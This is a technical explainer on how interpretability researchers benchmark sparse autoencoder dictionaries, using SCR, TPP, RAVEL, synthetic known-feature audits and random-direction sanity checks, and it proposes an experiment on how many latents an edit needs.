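A small unit count is evidence that a dictionary is good only if worse dictionaries usually need more changes. To check this, researchers need either dictionaries they know to be bad or activations whose true features they know. Some of the relevant benchmarks reverse the usual measurement by fixing the number of latents an experimenter removes (the *budget*) and scoring the effect.

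### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The budgeted benchmarks grew out of SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and colleagues introduced along with their circuits of latents. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to distinguish professors' short biographies from nurses'. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could rely on gender. On test data with all four combinations of gender and profession, it was 63% accurate, compared with 93% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

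The researchers then inspected the latents that influenced the classifier most and picked out the 55 that were irrelevant to profession. Ablating these raised accuracy to 88.5%, and retraining the classifier afterwards raised it to 93%.

However, the same job takes far fewer than 55 latents. Ten of them came from an SAE on the model's embedding, which turns each token into a vector before the model considers any context. Ablating only these ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, almost nine tenths of the improvement. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84%, so the two groups have largely the same effect on average. They differ more on the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handled worst, where ablating the ten gave 72.3% and ablating the 45 gave 58.5%. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) report similar averages in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*,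 and they also reached 90% with a single TopK SAE at the layer that the classifier reads.

The task may not need an SAE. Embedding latents can respond only to single tokens, such as "she". A new classifier trained at layer 1 on biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted was 93.7% accurate. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, the same approach gave 86.5%. The count of ten may therefore be low mostly because a few words give away a person's gender.

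### Two scores with a fixed budget

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic score for SAEs, *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR). In the version without a judge, they train a probe (a linear classifier) with weights w to detect the unwanted label, such as gender. Each latent j then gets an attribution score:

(dⱼ · w) × (average strength on one class − average strength on the other)

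They ablate the N latents with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, and apply the biased classifier to the result without retraining it. The score is

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

where each A is accuracy on the wanted label in balanced test data. A_biased is the biased classifier's accuracy before ablation, A_ablated is its accuracy afterwards, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. With the SHIFT figures above, ablating all 55 latents would score (88.5 − 63)/(93 − 63) = 0.85, and ablating the ten embedding latents would score 0.75.

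SCR needs data with two labels that researchers can make coincide. *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) works with any set of classes, such as five professions. Researchers train a probe for each class, ablate the N latents that contribute most to one of the probes, and compare the damage:

TPP = average fall in accuracy of the targeted probe − average fall in accuracy of the other probes

If ablating the latents for "dentist" lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 95% to 70% and the other probes' accuracy from 95% to 92%, the score is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22.

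Both scores depend on a probe's accuracy, and neither requires running the rest of the model. They show whether a few latents contain most of the information about a label that a linear probe can extract. This is only indirect evidence about the model's behaviour.

It is also unclear what the budget should be. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues tried budgets from 5 to 500 and used 20 for their main results, because a person could inspect that many latents. The SAE designs ranked similarly at budgets from 5 to 50 but not at 500. In the 2024 study, they had raised N until the SAEs' scores differed significantly, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how many latents a good SAE should have for a concept.

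A fixed budget may also favour small dictionaries, because it is a larger share of their latents. This could explain why SCR fell for most designs as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. But Karvonen and colleagues found that most designs still scored lower at larger sizes across a range of budgets, so they suspect splitting and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, generally improved as they grew.

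### Scoring the same SAE more than once

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the scores in SAEBench, a benchmark Chanin had helped to build. In one test, Chanin scored the same public SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed. The table shows the average score and how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single measurement of each to distinguish them with 95% confidence.

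| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| SCR, budget 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, budget 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, budget 10 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| TPP, budget 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Concept detection with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |

For TPP at a budget of 10, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

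Chanin also followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. At budgets of 50 or more, SCR and TPP fell in all four as training continued. At a budget of 10, TPP rose in all four but SCR fell in two. Reconstruction and concept detection improved throughout.

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR and TPP rose on average during training. This may be compatible with Chanin's finding, because the 2024 runs lasted 200 million tokens and most of the gain usually came in the first 10% of training, whereas Chanin measured the trend only after the first 100 million tokens.

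A falling score doesn't necessarily mean the metric is bad, though Chanin treats it as a clear sign of that. Longer training might improve reconstruction while splitting concepts among more latents, and a score that is higher when fewer latents hold a concept should then fall. Researchers need to know the true features to tell whether the score or the SAE is at fault.

### Activations with known features

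*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activations for this purpose. The standard version has 16,384 features, each with a random direction, and some are much more common than others. About two thirds belong to trees, in which a feature can occur only with its parent and never with its siblings. Similarly, an animal can be a dog only if it is a mammal, and it cannot also be a cat. Each activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a lower-bound test, because an SAE design that fails even when every feature is a direction is very unlikely to work on a real model.

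Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations. Each had 4,096 latents, enough for the most common quarter of the features. To measure an SAE's true quality, Chanin paired its latents with features and averaged the cosine similarity of their directions. The comparison also included a perfect dictionary with the 4,096 true directions and the exact strengths.

The table shows how closely each benchmark score's ranking of the trained SAEs matched their ranking by true quality. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

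| Score | Budget 10 | Budget 100 | Budget 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, for the 4,096 most common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, for rarer features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

At a budget of 500, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. This is the least surprising result, because 500 latents are about an eighth of the dictionary, while each unwanted label in these tasks depended only on whether one feature, or either of two, was present. More troubling, at a budget of 10, SCR put the 35 trained SAEs in roughly the right order but ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of them.

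TPP at a budget of 10 had almost no relation to quality. At every budget, it also tracked quality better for features that the SAEs had no room for than for those they could have learned. TPP did no better against a second measure of true quality, based on whether latents are active when their features are present. For the common features, TPP and this measure were negatively correlated at every budget in the table.

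The audit has several limits. It used only 9 to 12 SCR tasks for each of three random seeds. When Chanin changed how often the features occurred or how much their strengths varied, the SCR correlation at a budget of 10 ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each of these variants had only five trained SAEs. The training results come from a single language model. RAVEL needs a language model to edit, so Chanin could not check it against known features.

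SCR and TPP can detect a badly broken dictionary, even though they rank working ones unreliably. When Chanin shuffled a real SAE's directions among its latents, SCR at a budget of 10 fell from 0.208 to about zero, and TPP, which is noisier, fell from 0.046 to 0.004. Both scores were also near zero for a dictionary with random weights. Concept detection and automatic interpretability scores barely changed after the shuffle, because they do not use the latents' directions.

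### Why a correct dictionary can lose

Chanin does not explain the perfect dictionary's low rank, but a budget larger than the task needs is one possible cause. Suppose one dictionary has a single latent for gender and another splits gender equally among ten latents. With a budget of 10, the experimenter must also remove nine unrelated latents from the correct dictionary. If some of those help to identify the profession, the scores might be:

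| Dictionary | SCR at budget 1 | SCR at budget 10 | Latents needed for an SCR of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for gender | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Gender split among ten latents | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9 |

Fixing the budget at 10 units favours the split dictionary over the correct one. Counting the fewest units that suffice avoids this particular problem and favours the correct dictionary.

Another possible cause would affect unit counts too. SCR does not retrain the classifier after the ablation, so its threshold may no longer be suitable. Suppose the wanted feature T and the unwanted feature S are each either present (1) or absent (0), and the classifier computes T + 2S. In the biased training data this is always 3 or 0, so the classifier answers "yes" above 1.5. On balanced data it then does as follows:

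| T | S | No ablation | Half of S removed | All of S removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3, right | 2, right | 1, wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1, wrong | 1, wrong | 1, wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 2, wrong | 1, right | 0, right |
| 0 | 0 | 0, right | 0, right | 0, right |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 75% | 50% |

Removing S completely does not help, because T alone does not reach the old threshold. A dictionary that captures only half of S would therefore beat a perfect one. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 after removing S completely would raise accuracy to 100%. The effect would be weaker with features that vary in strength, and the perfect dictionary did beat most of the trained SAEs. To test both explanations, researchers could repeat the comparison with budgets of 1 and 2 and reset the threshold after each ablation.

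### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also began with artificial activations. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK closely matched only three of the 3,200 despite explaining about two thirds of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

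Real activations have no known features to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues instead prevented parts of the SAE from learning. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents, and compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds of restricted ones:

- With *frozen directions*, each latent keeps its random starting direction, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With *partly frozen directions*, a latent's direction can change, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
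- With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent stay random, while the activation thresholds and the directions can still change.

They tested causal editing with SAEBench's version of RAVEL, the benchmark that moves Paris to Japan. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept detection with one latent | Causal editing |
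|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Partly frozen directions | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that partly frozen directions scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72. Fully frozen directions did much worse, only slightly better than leaving the model unedited, which would score about 0.5. At the two other layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. Similar scores at those layers show little, because no dictionary edited the model well.

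The partly frozen directions are also less random than they sound. If r is a latent's starting direction and f is any direction perpendicular to it, the rule allows training to reach

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, with a cosine similarity typically about 0.02 in absolute value. Training could therefore raise a latent's similarity to a feature from 0.02 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has practically no chance of being able to match a given feature exactly, but their calculation does not rule out partial matches like this.

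A partial match could be enough for editing. Most random directions barely affect a model, as an earlier section described, so the learned part of d might cause most of an edit's effect. The scores fit this explanation. As the minimum similarity rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the largest possible learned part shrank from 0.6 to 0.44 and 0.31, and the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681. These falls are no larger than the variation between training runs, but the score drops more clearly, to about 0.55, when the directions are fully frozen.

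Other researchers randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on untrained models scored similarly on interpretability and reconstruction to SAEs trained on trained models. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues ran a small version of this test with Pythia-1B. SCR was much lower for the untrained model, as it should be, but TPP was higher. They warn against reading much into the TPP result, because probes start from a lower accuracy on an untrained model.

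### Editing success without a count

Intervention economy depends on how many latents these causal edits changed. SAEBench's version of RAVEL trains a mask to choose the latents, but neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues mention limiting the mask's size or penalising larger masks. With about 160 active latents per token, a mask could change around 320 for a typical pair of cities. The fully trained SAE might have needed five changes and the partly frozen one 200, and they could still have got the same score. The experiment therefore compares how well edits work with each dictionary, but not how many latents those edits change.

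Reconstruction error also complicates the comparison. SAEBench keeps the error when it computes SCR and TPP but drops it for RAVEL, because keeping it often lowered the overall score by about 0.02. For the SAE with frozen directions, dropping the error discards 43% of the variance, so some of that SAE's low score may come from damage to the activation. Error alone cannot explain the ranking, since the SAE with a frozen encoder reconstructed activations even less well but produced better edits.

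The earlier frozen-decoder test by Makelov and colleagues did limit the number of latents. In that test, ordinary SAEs clearly beat frozen ones only when they were trained on the task itself. That advantage fits the low editing score for frozen directions in the newer study. The result that seems to contradict this comes from freezing the directions only partly, which is a much weaker restriction.

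Korznikov and colleagues also answer a likely objection, that groups of latents may capture concepts even if single latents do not. They point out that researchers usually label and steer latents one at a time. Even when five latents could be used to detect a concept, the best restricted SAE was only 3–8% behind the fully trained one. They present their results as a criticism of current tests, not of SAEs as a whole, and suggest that developers compare new designs with the restricted versions.

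Chanin describes the audit as complementary to this work and advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. The audit's most reliable alternative, concept detection on 113 datasets, involves no edits, so it measures how well a few latents detect a concept but not whether changing those latents would have the intended effect.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would combine the restricted dictionaries with a limit on the number of changes. Researchers would train ordinary, partly frozen and fully frozen SAEs on the same data, with the same sparsity and several random seeds. For each SAE, they would train masks that may change at most a set number of latents, such as 1, 2, 4 or 8. They would keep the reconstruction error, measure the target effect and the side effects separately on new cities, and report the edit magnitude.

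Suppose the trained SAEs needed four latents to reach a target effect within a given limit on side effects. A small count would be good evidence for learned directions if the partly frozen SAEs needed 64, but almost no evidence if they also needed about four.

Random directions are only one way for a dictionary to be wrong, so the test also needs known features. Researchers could add a simple network to the synthetic activations, whose outputs depend on chosen features in a known way, and work out how many features each edit must change. They could then compare the true dictionary with trained SAEs and with deliberately flawed dictionaries, including one that splits features and one that has a separate entry for each common combination. For each dictionary, they would find the smallest set of latents that produces each edit within the limit on side effects, using the same set for all inputs.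 A low count would be a sound measure of quality if the true dictionary usually needed the fewest latents and the others ranked in order of their true quality. If the flawed dictionaries often needed as few latents or fewer, the count could not identify the correct one.
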